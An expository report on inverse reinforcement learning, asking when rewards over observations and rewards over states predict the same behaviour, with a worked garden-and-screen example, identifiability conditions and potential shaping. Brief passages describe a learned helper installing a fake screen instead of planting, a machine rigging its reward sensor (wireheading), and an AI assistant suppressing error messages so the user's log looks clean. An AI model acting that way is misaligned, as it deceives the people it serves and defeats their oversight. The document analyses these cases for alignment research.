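# When rewards over observations and rewards over states predict the same behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

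## Inferring a person's rewards from behaviour: the basic concepts

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what the person does. Given a record of the person's choices and a model of the situation in which the person made them, an observer looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions a labour economist who wants to infer workers' utility function from their choices between job offers, and a health researcher who wants to infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade risk against benefit.

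Two people can behave the same way but want different things. For example, one may want there to be flowers in a garden, while the other wants to see flowers when looking out at it. As long as the view matches the garden, both will plant and water in the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart. Working out exactly when this happens, and what ends it, is a mathematical problem that requires some definitions.

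Researchers studied how to infer rewards from behaviour before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for solving it and noted that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

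### The Markov decision process

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its parts are:

- a set of states, where a state s is a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions a that the person can take;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the person takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R, which gives a number R(s) to each state;
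- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Some authors let the reward depend on the action or the next state as well. Ng and Russell had it depend only on the state, which is enough here.

A policy π is a rule for choosing. It gives the probability π(a|s) that the person takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

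R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10, and a single reward of 1 ten steps from now contributes about 0.35. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a good policy. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as swapping the input and the output. The observer knows everything in the MDP except the reward R, has either the policy itself or recorded sequences of states and actions, and must find the R that best explains them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the basic problem as finding the reward that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment.

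*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides imitation learning into methods that copy the expert's behaviour and methods that try to infer the expert's hidden objective. Copying works while the environment stays the same, but a policy only lists responses to particular circumstances. Arora and Doshi point out that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

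A reward that merely reproduces the recorded behaviour is good enough for imitation in the old environment, but Cao and colleagues argue that predicting what people will do once the environment has changed may require the reward they actually have. They take the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a model fitted to people's decisions under one policy regime fails under another because people adapt. The advantage of a reward over a copied policy therefore appears in new circumstances, where the wrong reward can also cause errors.

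### Optimal and soft-optimal behaviour

To infer rewards from choices, the observer must assume something about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that they choose optimally. An optimal person typically takes the same action every time they are in a given state, however slight its advantage. A single choice of this kind shows which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues conclude only that the observed action is a best one, since others may be equally good. The observer can learn more by watching the same person in other situations. One-off choices between certain outcomes only fill in more of the ranking, but choices between gambles can also show how far apart the outcomes are in value. Someone who gives up a sure second-best outcome for a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst has shown that the second-best lies no more than 60 per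 cent of the way up from the worst to the best. With enough different gambles, an observer can close in on the exact proportion.

Real people are less regular than that. They mostly take the better option and sometimes the worse one, and they slip more often when little is at stake. The standard way to model this is to suppose that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the person's choice probabilities, a measure of how evenly spread they are, and λ is the weight on randomness. A policy that maximises this sum is soft-optimal. It has an explicit formula:

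π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with the sum over all actions b.

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing soft-optimally from then on. It consists of the reward now and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′,

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with the sum over all actions b.

V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonus. The person takes every action with some positive probability, and better actions are more likely. When λ is large, the choices are close to uniformly random, and as λ shrinks to zero the person's behaviour approaches ordinary maximisation of expected reward.

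The slips turn out to be very informative. Take two actions a and b in the same state, divide their probabilities, and take the logarithm. The sums cancel and what remains is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

Suppose a soft-optimal person faces two options and takes the first 73 times in 100. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the first option is better by about one λ. If the person takes it 95 times in 100, it is better by about three λ. An optimal person with either preference would take the first option every time, so an observer would learn the order of the options but not the strength of the preference. With soft-optimal choices, the observer can infer that strength from frequencies in a single situation, without varying the gambles on offer. The result is in units of λ, so an observer who does not know λ learns the ratios between preferences but not their absolute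 sizes.

With enough data, the observer can treat the frequencies as known. Cao and colleagues note that if a soft-optimal person can get from every state to every other by some sequence of actions, they will eventually try every action in every state. The observer can then recover both the policy and the transition probabilities by counting. Even without sampling error, a gap remains between Q and R, because Q combines the reward of the present state with the value the person expects afterwards.

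The formula does not require people to seek out randomness for its own sake. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice derived the same formula by assuming that the person is a strict maximiser whose options each get a small private shock at each moment, such as a passing mood, that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution, with unit scale and mean zero) and λ is 1, the two accounts give the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour. Data on states and actions therefore cannot show which account is true, but this does not matter for inferring the reward, which is the same in both.

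### What a reward can depend on

A state is a full description of the situation, so it has to include the person's own eyes. The standard treatment already does this. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides the world into the agent, which makes the decisions, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent. For a person or an animal, Sutton and Barto count the muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment. *Inverse reinforcement learning conditioned on brain scan* (2019) reproduces an early informal statement of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer starts with measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment that also includes the agent's body.

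There is also a practical reason to include the window and the eyes in the state. If the state listed only the plants in the garden, a reward for seeing flowers could not be a function of the state, because the same plants look different through a clean window, a dirty one or a closed shutter. With the window and the eyes included, rewards "over states" and rewards "over experiences" are both functions on the same set of states. The observer can then use one theory for both and ask which part of the state the reward depends on.

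Some terms make this exact. An observation o is what the person perceives in a state. The observation kernel O is the table of probabilities O(o|s) of each observation in each state, and it works as a matrix with one row per state. If the person sees flowers for certain when the garden is in flower and the air is clear, that row has a 1 under "flowers" and zeros elsewhere. In fog it might have 0.7 under "flowers" and 0.3 under "grey". The world part w of a state is the part outside the person's experience, such as whether the garden is really in flower. Three kinds of reward follow:

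- A state reward R may depend on anything in the state.
- An outcome reward u is a state reward that depends on the world part alone. Changing what the person sees, while the garden stays as it is, leaves u unchanged.
- An observation reward r depends on the observation alone. Changing the garden without changing what the person sees leaves r unchanged.

A device that fools the senses is then another feature of the state. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar construction for a machine that learns from a reward signal. In their model a principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state and issues a reward, but the machine receives that reward only after a "self-delusion function", which depends on the state, has acted on it. The function ordinarily leaves the reward unchanged, but if the machine has rigged its sensor to report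 1, the function returns 1 whatever reward the judge issued. Here the distortion affects what a person sees of a garden rather than the reward a machine receives, but it is treated as part of the state in the same way.

### The garden

The smallest example that shows the whole difficulty has three states. In G, the garden is in flower and the person sees flowers. In B, the garden is bare and the person sees that it is bare. In S, the garden is also bare, but a screen in front of it shows flowers, so the person sees exactly what they would see in G.

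| State | World part | Observation | Outcome reward u | Observation reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | in flower | flowers | 1 | 1 |
| S | bare | flowers | 0 | 1 |
| B | bare | bare | 0 | 0 |

G and S are aliased states: they differ, but they produce the same observation. In the kernel their rows are identical.

From each available state, the person can stay put or move to any other available state, and the move always succeeds. For a person who has never come across such a screen, only G and B are available. We also assume that the person knows which state they are in, even in S, perhaps because they put the screen up themselves. The case where people see only part of the state is harder.

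Since every state offers the same moves, what happens after the next state is equally good wherever the person goes next. That part of the value cancels, and the soft-optimal formula reduces to something one can work out by hand. The odds of moving to state x rather than state y are

exp( γ(R(x) − R(y)) / λ ).

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, if flowers are worth 1 and a bare garden 0, the person moves to G about six times as often as to B. If flowers are worth 0.5, the ratio drops to about 2.5. An optimal person would go to G every time in both cases.

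Each reward in the table values only one thing, but plenty of people presumably care about both the flowers and the view. Researchers usually write such a mixture as a weighted sum of features, a form that Arora and Doshi describe as common in the field. Let α be the weight on the garden's being in flower and β the weight on the person's seeing flowers. Then G is worth α + β, S is worth β, and B is worth nothing. The outcome reward is the case α = 1, β = 0, and the observation reward is the case α = 0, β = 1. Every state reward on these three states has this form once B is set to zero, so the difference between valuing the fact and valuing the sight is how R(G) − R(B) divides between α and β.

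That division matters most to anyone who will act on the inferred reward. Evans and a co-author note in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that Stuart Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Suppose a helper, human or machine, has learned a reward from the person's past choices and now looks after the garden. Planting takes 0.3 in effort, on the same scale as the rewards, and putting up a screen takes 0.1. After subtracting effort, a helper that has learned the observation reward values the planted garden at 0.7 and the screen at 0.9, so it puts up the screen. A helper that has learned the outcome reward values the planted garden at 0.7 and the screen at −0.1, so it plants. If the person wanted flowers, the first helper has left them with a bare garden and a picture. The second helper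 has used three times the effort needed if the person only wanted the view.

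## The equivalence and its exact conditions

The two helpers in the garden act differently only because they can use a screen. Without one, the view always matches the garden, so the outcome reward and the observation reward give the same number to every state the person can bring about. Often the view can differ from the state, and then it matters which reward one starts from. Every observation reward produces exactly the same behaviour as some state reward, however unreliable the person's senses are, but finding an observation reward that matches a given state reward requires a condition on the observation kernel.

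### From an observation reward to a state reward

Take any observation reward r. In state s the person sees o with probability O(o|s), so the average reward for being in s is

(Or)(s) = Σ O(o|s) r(o), with the sum over all observations o.

This is the pullback of r. It gives one number to each state, so it is a state reward. In matrix terms, it is the kernel O multiplied by the column vector r. In the foggy garden, where the person sees flowers 70 per cent of the time and grey otherwise, a reward of 1 for flowers and 0 for grey pulls back to a state reward of 0.7.

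Now fix a policy and look at step t. Averaging within each state first and then across states, which is the law of total expectation, gives

E[r(oₜ)] = Σ P(sₜ = s) Σ O(o|s) r(o) = Σ P(sₜ = s) (Or)(s) = E[(Or)(sₜ)].

The outer sums run over states and the inner one over observations. Multiplying both ends by γᵗ and adding over all steps shows that the expected return under r equals the expected return under Or. The policy and the starting state were arbitrary, so this holds for every policy from every state, and the same policies are optimal for both rewards. A soft-optimal person also receives a bonus for randomness, but that bonus depends only on their choice probabilities in the states they pass through. Adding it to both returns keeps them equal, so the soft-optimal policy is also the same. The argument does not require the observation to be certain, or even usually right.

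The result does not depend much on the model of choice either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a change of reward that preserves some quantity also preserves everything that can be computed from it. Here the quantity is the list of expected returns, one for each policy and starting state. That list determines both the optimal policies and the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person, who takes actions with probabilities that rise with their value under optimal play. Assuming a different kind of human error therefore does not help an observer separate r from Or, provided that people in the new model respond to expected returns.

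Similar averages appear elsewhere. Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment, a reward that depends on the next state adds nothing to the theory, because one can replace it with its mean given the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution for any change of reward that preserves this mean. Observations are like next states in that the present situation fixes their probabilities but not which one occurs. The most similar average is in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studies people rating an AI system's work when they can see only part of it. The paper defines an operator that takes a value for each sequence of observations and returns the average value for each sequence of states. The pullback takes the same kind of average at each moment instead of over a whole sequence.

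### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the kernel stays fixed. If the person buys glasses halfway through the record, the same state produces different views before and after, so no single pullback works for both periods. Including the glasses in the state, along with the person's eyes and the direction of their gaze, often solves this. When the kernel differs between environments, one observation reward pulls back to two different state rewards, so a person with that reward can behave differently from someone who values the garden itself.

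The probabilities of today's observation must also depend only on today's state. Suppose fog lasts for several days and the state doesn't include the weather. Yesterday's view then helps to predict today's. A person who cares about the view may go away until the fog lifts, while a person whose reward is Or, computed from the average visibility over the year, has no reason to. Habituation causes a similar problem, because if the person stops noticing the flowers after a week, the chance of perceiving them in state G depends on how many days G has lasted. Again, one can add the weather or the number of days to the state, and the proof works on the enlarged set of states. The matching state reward may then depend on the weather or that number as well as on the garden.

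The assumption people are most likely to break is that rewards add up over time. For example, a visitor may want to see the flowers at least once in two days. One plan is to spend both days where the flowers are visible with probability one half, which gives a 75 per cent chance of at least one sighting. The other is to spend one day where they are certainly visible and one where they certainly are not, which gives a 100 per cent chance. The expected number of sightings is 1 in both plans. With no discounting over so short a time, any reward that the visitor adds up day by day gives the plans the same value, but this visitor prefers the second.

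The equivalence can be restored by averaging over whole sequences instead of single moments, as Lang and colleagues do. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, likewise start with rewards on single observations and remark that their results extend to a reward on the entire history of observations and actions. Such a reward still has an equivalent over states, but it depends on the history of states. The same approach works for a person who dislikes risk in the total reward, and who therefore prefers two sure half-successes to a gamble between success and failure with the same average.

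### From a state reward to an observation reward

An observation reward r is an exact twin of a state reward R if the two give every policy the same expected return from every reachable state. R has an exact twin if and only if R = Or on the reachable states for some r.

The "if" part is the result already proved. For "only if", write V(s) for the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, and P(s′|s) for the chance that the policy leads from s to s′. The return consists of the reward now and the discounted return from the next state, so

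R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

The returns therefore determine the reward. If r is a twin of R, then R has the same returns as Or, so they are the same function. The comparison has to cover every reachable state, because two different rewards can have equal returns from a single starting point. This can happen through potential shaping, in which changes to the reward cancel along every path.

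A state reward has a twin exactly when a system of linear equations has a solution. The system has one equation for each reachable state and one unknown, the reward r(o), for each observation. If there are n reachable states, every state reward has a twin exactly when O, with one row for each of these states, has rank n. Rank n means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, and it requires at least n observations. If the rank is lower, only some state rewards have twins.

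Under a deterministic kernel, each state produces exactly one observation, and a state reward R has an equivalent observation reward r exactly when R is constant across aliased states, those that produce the same observation. The condition is necessary because r assigns one value to each observation, and therefore the same value to every state that produces it. Conversely, if R meets this condition, r can be defined by giving each observation the value that R takes on the states that produce it.

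In the garden, G and B look different, so while only those two states are reachable, the outcome reward has the twin r(flowers) = 1 and r(bare) = 0. Once S is reachable, a twin would need r(flowers) = 1 to match G and r(flowers) = 0 to match S, which is impossible. The closest observation reward has r(flowers) = 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both G and S. The mixed reward, with weight α on the fact and β on the sight, differs by α between G and S, so when S is reachable it has a twin only if α = 0. When S is unreachable, r(flowers) = α + β works for every mixture.

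In this example, the outcome reward has no twin among the observation rewards, and it also produces different behaviour from all of them. The odds of moving to one state rather than another depend here on the difference between their rewards, so a soft-optimal person's choices reveal every difference between reachable states. Under any observation reward, the person moves to G and to S equally often. Under the outcome reward, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the person moves to G about six times as often as to S. In other environments, the available moves can hide some of these differences, so two rewards may produce the same behaviour without having the same returns.

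Lang and colleagues give an example of aliasing in software. An AI assistant installing a package can suppress error messages. When the installation succeeds, the user sees the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed them. If the user's reward includes a penalty for suppressing errors, it differs between states that look identical to the user, so no reward that depends only on the log can equal it.

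Only reachable states matter, because a state that no policy can bring about adds nothing to any expected return. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) similarly applies its rank condition only to states that are reachable from the previous step. An optimal person may not visit every reachable state. For example, they may never put up a screen even though they easily could. But a long enough record of a soft-optimal person's behaviour includes every state they can reach.

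Noisy kernels can fail the rank test even when no two states look the same. Lang and colleagues give an example with three states and three observations, in which the rows of the kernel are

(1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (3/8, 3/8, 1/4).

All three rows differ, so someone who could look at the same state many times would eventually know which it was. But the last row is the average of the other two, so for any r, the pullback's value in the last state is the average of its values in the other two. A state reward of 0, 0 and 1 therefore has no matching observation reward. A single look at the last state gives each observation with the same probability as a single look at a state chosen from the other two by a fair coin flip, so any observation reward has the same expected value in both cases.

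The same reasoning gives a general test. Call two mixtures of states look-alikes if they produce each observation with the same probability. Two aliased states are the simplest example. R has an exact twin if and only if it has the same average over every pair of look-alike mixtures. The condition is necessary because any observation reward has the same average over both mixtures. Conversely, if the equations R = Or have no solution, then some weighted sum of the rows of O is zero while the same weighted sum of the values of R is not. Since every row sums to 1, the weights sum to zero. Moving the negative weights to the other side and rescaling each side to sum to 1 gives a pair of look-alike mixtures with different averages of R.

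An outcome reward can have more than one exact twin. Suppose that in fog the person sees the true state of the garden 70 per cent of the time and grey otherwise, whether or not the garden is in flower. The outcome reward then has infinitely many twins. One gives 1.43 to flowers, 0 to grey and 0 to bare. Another gives 1 to flowers, 1 to grey and −0.43 to bare. Both predict the same behaviour, so even an observer who knew that the person cared only about the view could not tell whether they liked seeing grey.

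### Reading the state back from the observation

Converting a reward over states into an equivalent reward over observations requires that the observation carry enough information to recover the state. Even a fully deterministic observation can fail this condition, because several states can produce the same observation. With the screen available, for example, the view of the garden is a deterministic function of the state, but two states share a view, so the outcome reward has no equivalent reward over observations. Lang and colleagues make the same point about human feedback. Converting a reward over observations into one over states doesn't require determinism.

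Two conditions from reinforcement learning research on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) make this exact. In a POMDP, a learner receives observations and never sees the state directly. Although that research concerns how many trials a learner needs to find a good policy, and the person in the garden already knows the state, the conditions on the kernel still apply.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, named an environment a block Markov decision process, or block MDP, if each observation can come from only one state. A state may still produce many different observations. The flowering garden can look different at dawn, at noon and in the rain, as long as none of these views ever occurs when the garden is bare. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one for each state, and a decoding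 function f maps each observation to its state. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner with a good decoder faces an ordinary MDP over the few hidden states.

If a decoder f recovers the state from each observation, every state reward R has an equivalent observation reward, r(o) = R(f(o)). Every observation that can occur in state s gets the value R(s), so the average over those observations is also R(s), however random they are. Du and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such a decoder exists looks severe. Citing earlier results, they say the assumption is necessary for efficient learning if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the hidden state.

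Liu and colleagues use a weaker condition, which they call weakly revealing. It allows every observation to occur in every state, but requires the kernel to have full rank by some margin, meaning that its smallest singular value is at least some positive number α. They prove that the kernel has full rank exactly when no two mixtures of different states produce the same distribution of observations. They credit earlier work with finding the condition, and *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) gives a learning guarantee in which the number of samples depends on the smallest singular value.

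If the smallest singular value is at least α, then every R has a twin at most 1/α times as large as R, where the size of a reward is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Liu and colleagues point out that block MDPs satisfy this condition with α at least 1 divided by the square root of the number of observations. In a block MDP, the person could work out the state from one observation and value the observation accordingly, whereas in a typical weakly revealing process one observation may tell them very little, and the twin matches R only on average.

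Full rank guarantees that every state reward has an equivalent observation reward, but a particular state reward may have one without full rank. Liu and colleagues describe a combination lock with a good and a bad state at each step, which produce the same observations until the last step. The learner gets a reward of 1 only for being in the good state at the last step. This reward has an equivalent observation reward because the last observation shows which state the learner is in. The number of trials needed to learn to open the lock still grows exponentially with its length.

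Both conditions also have versions that use several observations. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) treats the block MDP as the special case in which one observation is enough to decode the state. For environments with more states than observations, Liu and colleagues use the next m observations under various sequences of actions. In the garden, further observations do not help, because a person who stays put keeps seeing flowers in both G and S, and any other move leads to the same place from either. A history that includes the person's own actions does help, because someone who put up the screen can remember doing so. A reward for seeing flowers without having put up a screen would match the outcome reward, although it is hard to describe someone with that reward as caring only about the view.

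### When the observation is almost always right

Most people have useful but imperfect information about the state of their garden. Suppose each reachable state has a distinct typical observation, which the person sees with probability at least 1 − ε when the garden is in that state. The naive twin of R gives each typical observation the value R gives its state, and gives every other observation some number between the lowest and highest values of R.

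Let D be the spread of R, the difference between its highest and lowest values on reachable states. In any state the naive twin gives the right value with probability at least 1 − ε, and otherwise it is wrong by at most D. The average error is therefore at most εD. Over time these errors add up to at most

δ = εD(1 + γ + γ² + …) = εD/(1 − γ).

This bound holds for every policy, so the value of the best policy also changes by at most δ. The value Q(s,a) of each action changes by at most δ too, because it is the sum of one reward, wrong by at most εD, and a discounted future value, wrong by at most γδ, and these two bounds add up to δ. Replacing R with the naive twin can therefore lower one action's value by at most δ and raise another's by at most δ, so a best action stays best if its value under R exceeds that of every alternative by more than 2δ. The bonus for randomness is the same under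 both rewards, so the bound on values also covers soft-optimal behaviour, and the log-odds between two actions change by at most 2δ/λ.

With 1 per cent misperception, a spread of 1 and γ = 0.9, δ is 0.1, so a lead of more than 0.2 is safe, on a scale where returns range from 0 to 10. The effect in the two-state garden is much smaller than the bound. The naive twin pulls back to 0.99 for the flowering garden and 0.01 for the bare one, and at λ = 0.5 the odds of moving to G rather than B fall from about 6.0 to about 5.8.

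Narrow leads can reverse, though. Suppose the person values a bed of roses at 1, tulips at 0.505, daffodils at 0.5 and bare soil at 0. From the window, they mistake tulips for bare soil 1 per cent of the time, and daffodils for roses equally often. The naive twin then pulls back to just under 0.5 for tulips and 0.505 for daffodils. If the shop has only these two one year, the person who values the flowers plants tulips, and the person who values the naive view plants daffodils. Even if the choice were permanent, the lead would be worth at most 0.05, well within the margin of 0.2.

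The spread matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the garden can also catch fire, at a value of −100, and the person mistakes evening light on the flowers for fire 1 per cent of the time. The spread is now 101 and δ is 10.1, which is more than the difference in value between a garden always in flower and one always bare. Under the naive twin, the flowering garden is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. If the bare garden never looks on fire, the person who values only the view prefers the bare garden.

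The bound also requires each state to have its own typical observation. When the screen is available, G and S both produce the view of flowers with certainty. Any observation reward that matches the state reward in G is therefore off by 1 at every step in S, even though there is no misperception in the ordinary sense.

If ε is below one half, an exact twin can replace the naive one. It gives zero reward to observations that are not typical of any state, and the rewards of the typical observations are found by inverting a matrix. This matrix contains the kernel's columns for the typical observations, ordered so that each state's own observation lies on the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is at least 1 − ε, and the other entries in its row sum to at most ε, which is smaller. Such a matrix, called diagonally dominant, always has an inverse, because no nonzero reward r over the typical observations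 can have a pullback of zero in every state. In the state whose typical observation has the largest reward in absolute value, that observation contributes at least 1 − ε times this value to the average, and the others together can cancel at most ε times it, so the average cannot be zero. For the garden that sometimes seems to be on fire, the exact twin raises the reward for seeing flowers from 1 to about 2.02, just enough to offset the false alarms.

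### When the observation is often wrong

A reward over states can have an exact twin over observations even when the observations are quite noisy. Suppose a person misperceives the garden 40 per cent of the time, whether it is flowering (G) or bare (B). An observation reward of 3 for seeing flowers and −2 for seeing a bare garden then averages 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 in G and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 in B, which matches the outcome reward. A person with this observation reward therefore has the same optimal and soft-optimal policies as a person who wants the garden to be in flower.

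*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) uses the same algebra to derive the same numbers for a different problem. In that problem, random errors sometimes flip the reward signal a machine learns from, whereas the noise in the garden affects a person's perception. The paper replaces each possible signal with a surrogate reward, chosen so that the average over the errors equals the true reward. In general, the surrogates are the true rewards multiplied by the inverse of the table of error probabilities. If errors flip 1 and 0 with the same probability e, the surrogate is (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) for a signal of 1 and −e/(1 − 2e) for a signal of 0.

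| Chance of misperception | Reward for seeing flowers | Reward for seeing a bare garden | Standard deviation of one day's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.010 | −0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 2.4 |
| 49% | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 |
| 50% | no twin | no twin | – |
| 60% | −2 | 3 | 2.4 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, the exact twin is almost the same as the naive one. The twin's rewards grow without limit as the error rate approaches 50 per cent. At 50 per cent the rows of the kernel are identical, so only constant rewards have twins. Above 50 per cent the view is wrong more often than right, and the twin changes sign. Someone who enjoys seeing a bare garden would then plant flowers, because a garden with flowers is more likely to look bare.

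Two people whose rewards are twins behave alike, but the rewards they receive each day can differ. At 40 per cent misperception, the person who values the flowering garden itself gets 1 every day, while the person with the observation reward gets 3 on some days and −2 on others. Their choices match only because both respond to the average, and would differ if they disliked risk. The extra variance also slows learning for a machine that uses surrogate rewards. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed, which grows as one over the squared determinant of the error table. The determinant is 0.2 at 40 per cent misperception, so the bound is 25 times what it would be without errors.

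An observer might reject a reward of 3 for seeing flowers and −2 for not seeing them, as too extreme and too neatly matched to the error rate, and allow only the ordinary values of 1 and 0. With 40 per cent misperception, these give an expected reward of 0.6 in the flowering garden and 0.4 in the bare one, so the difference between the two states shrinks from 1 to 0.2. If the observer knows that λ is 0.5, this is easy to detect, because the person would choose the flowering garden only about 1.4 times as often as the bare one, compared with six times for someone who has the outcome reward. But the odds depend on the difference divided by λ, so a person with the ordinary observation reward and a λ of 0.1 also chooses the flowering garden six times as often. An observer who does not know how randomly the person chooses cannot tell this person from a less consistent one who values the garden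 itself.

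## Other reasons why behaviour leaves the reward open

Uncertainty about λ is one reason why behaviour leaves the reward open. Researchers have found several other ways that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, most of which have nothing to do with perception. These would leave the reward open even if the observer knew whether the person cared about the flowers or the view.

In this report, the ambiguity set is the set of all rewards that would have produced the same behaviour in a given environment. Its size depends on the environment, on how the person chooses, and on what the observer allows a reward to depend on.

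### Rewards that make a policy optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the person takes action a₁ in every state. This covers any policy without randomness, because one can relabel the actions in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal action. If the reward depends only on the state, the present reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. So a₁ is a best action everywhere if and only if

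Σ T(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a,

where V(s) is the expected return from s under the person's policy and both sums run over next states.

To turn this into a condition on rewards, let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when every entry of

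(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is at least zero, for every action a. These inequalities are linear in R. If two rewards satisfy them, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either.

A constant reward makes any behaviour optimal, because it gives every state the same value. The Gradient points out that one such reward, zero everywhere, is always a possible solution. Cao and colleagues mention a reward that gives a positive amount for the observed action and zero for any other. If the amount is the same in every state, this reward also explains any deterministic policy, since no policy can do better than collect that amount at every step.

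In the two-state garden, for a person who always goes to G, the inequalities reduce to R(G) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 for G and 0 for B satisfy this, as do 100 and 99, or 5 and 5. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell's algorithms choose one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out constant rewards such as 5 and 5, but it adds no evidence about the person.

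### Potential shaping

A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. This matters to people who train machines by reinforcement learning, because they often add rewards along the way to guide the machine and do not want to change what it ends up doing. The answer is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace R with

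R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward may now depend on the current state, the action and the next state. For example, the garden could have γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B, and potentials Φ(G) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G to G | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | 0.8 |
| G to B | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| B to G | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.8 |
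| B to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who starts in G and stays there gets a return of 10 under the original reward and 8 under the shaped one. Someone who starts in G, moves to B and stays there gets 1 and −1. Both plans lose 2, the potential of the starting state. Every path loses the potential of its starting state, because shaping adds each later state's potential when the person enters it and subtracts it one step later, and the two terms cancel after discounting. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the person cannot change where they start. From B, where the potential is 0, every plan has the same return as before. For example, moving to G and staying there gives 9 under both rewards.

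Skalse and colleagues show that shaping also lowers the soft-optimal value Q(s,a) of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, so a soft-optimal person makes the same mistakes as often as before. An observer who took the shaped numbers literally would conclude that this person gets more out of making a bare garden flower (1.8) than out of keeping a flowering one (0.8), and no record of behaviour in the garden could prove the observer wrong.

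*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. Such a bug would arise in the garden if a trainer added the bonus of 1.8 for every move from B to G but left out the matching penalty for the move back. Staying in G would still give 10, but repeatedly letting the garden die and replanting it would give 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62 every two steps, or about 13.8 in total, so this cycle would become the best policy.

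### What soft-optimal choices leave open

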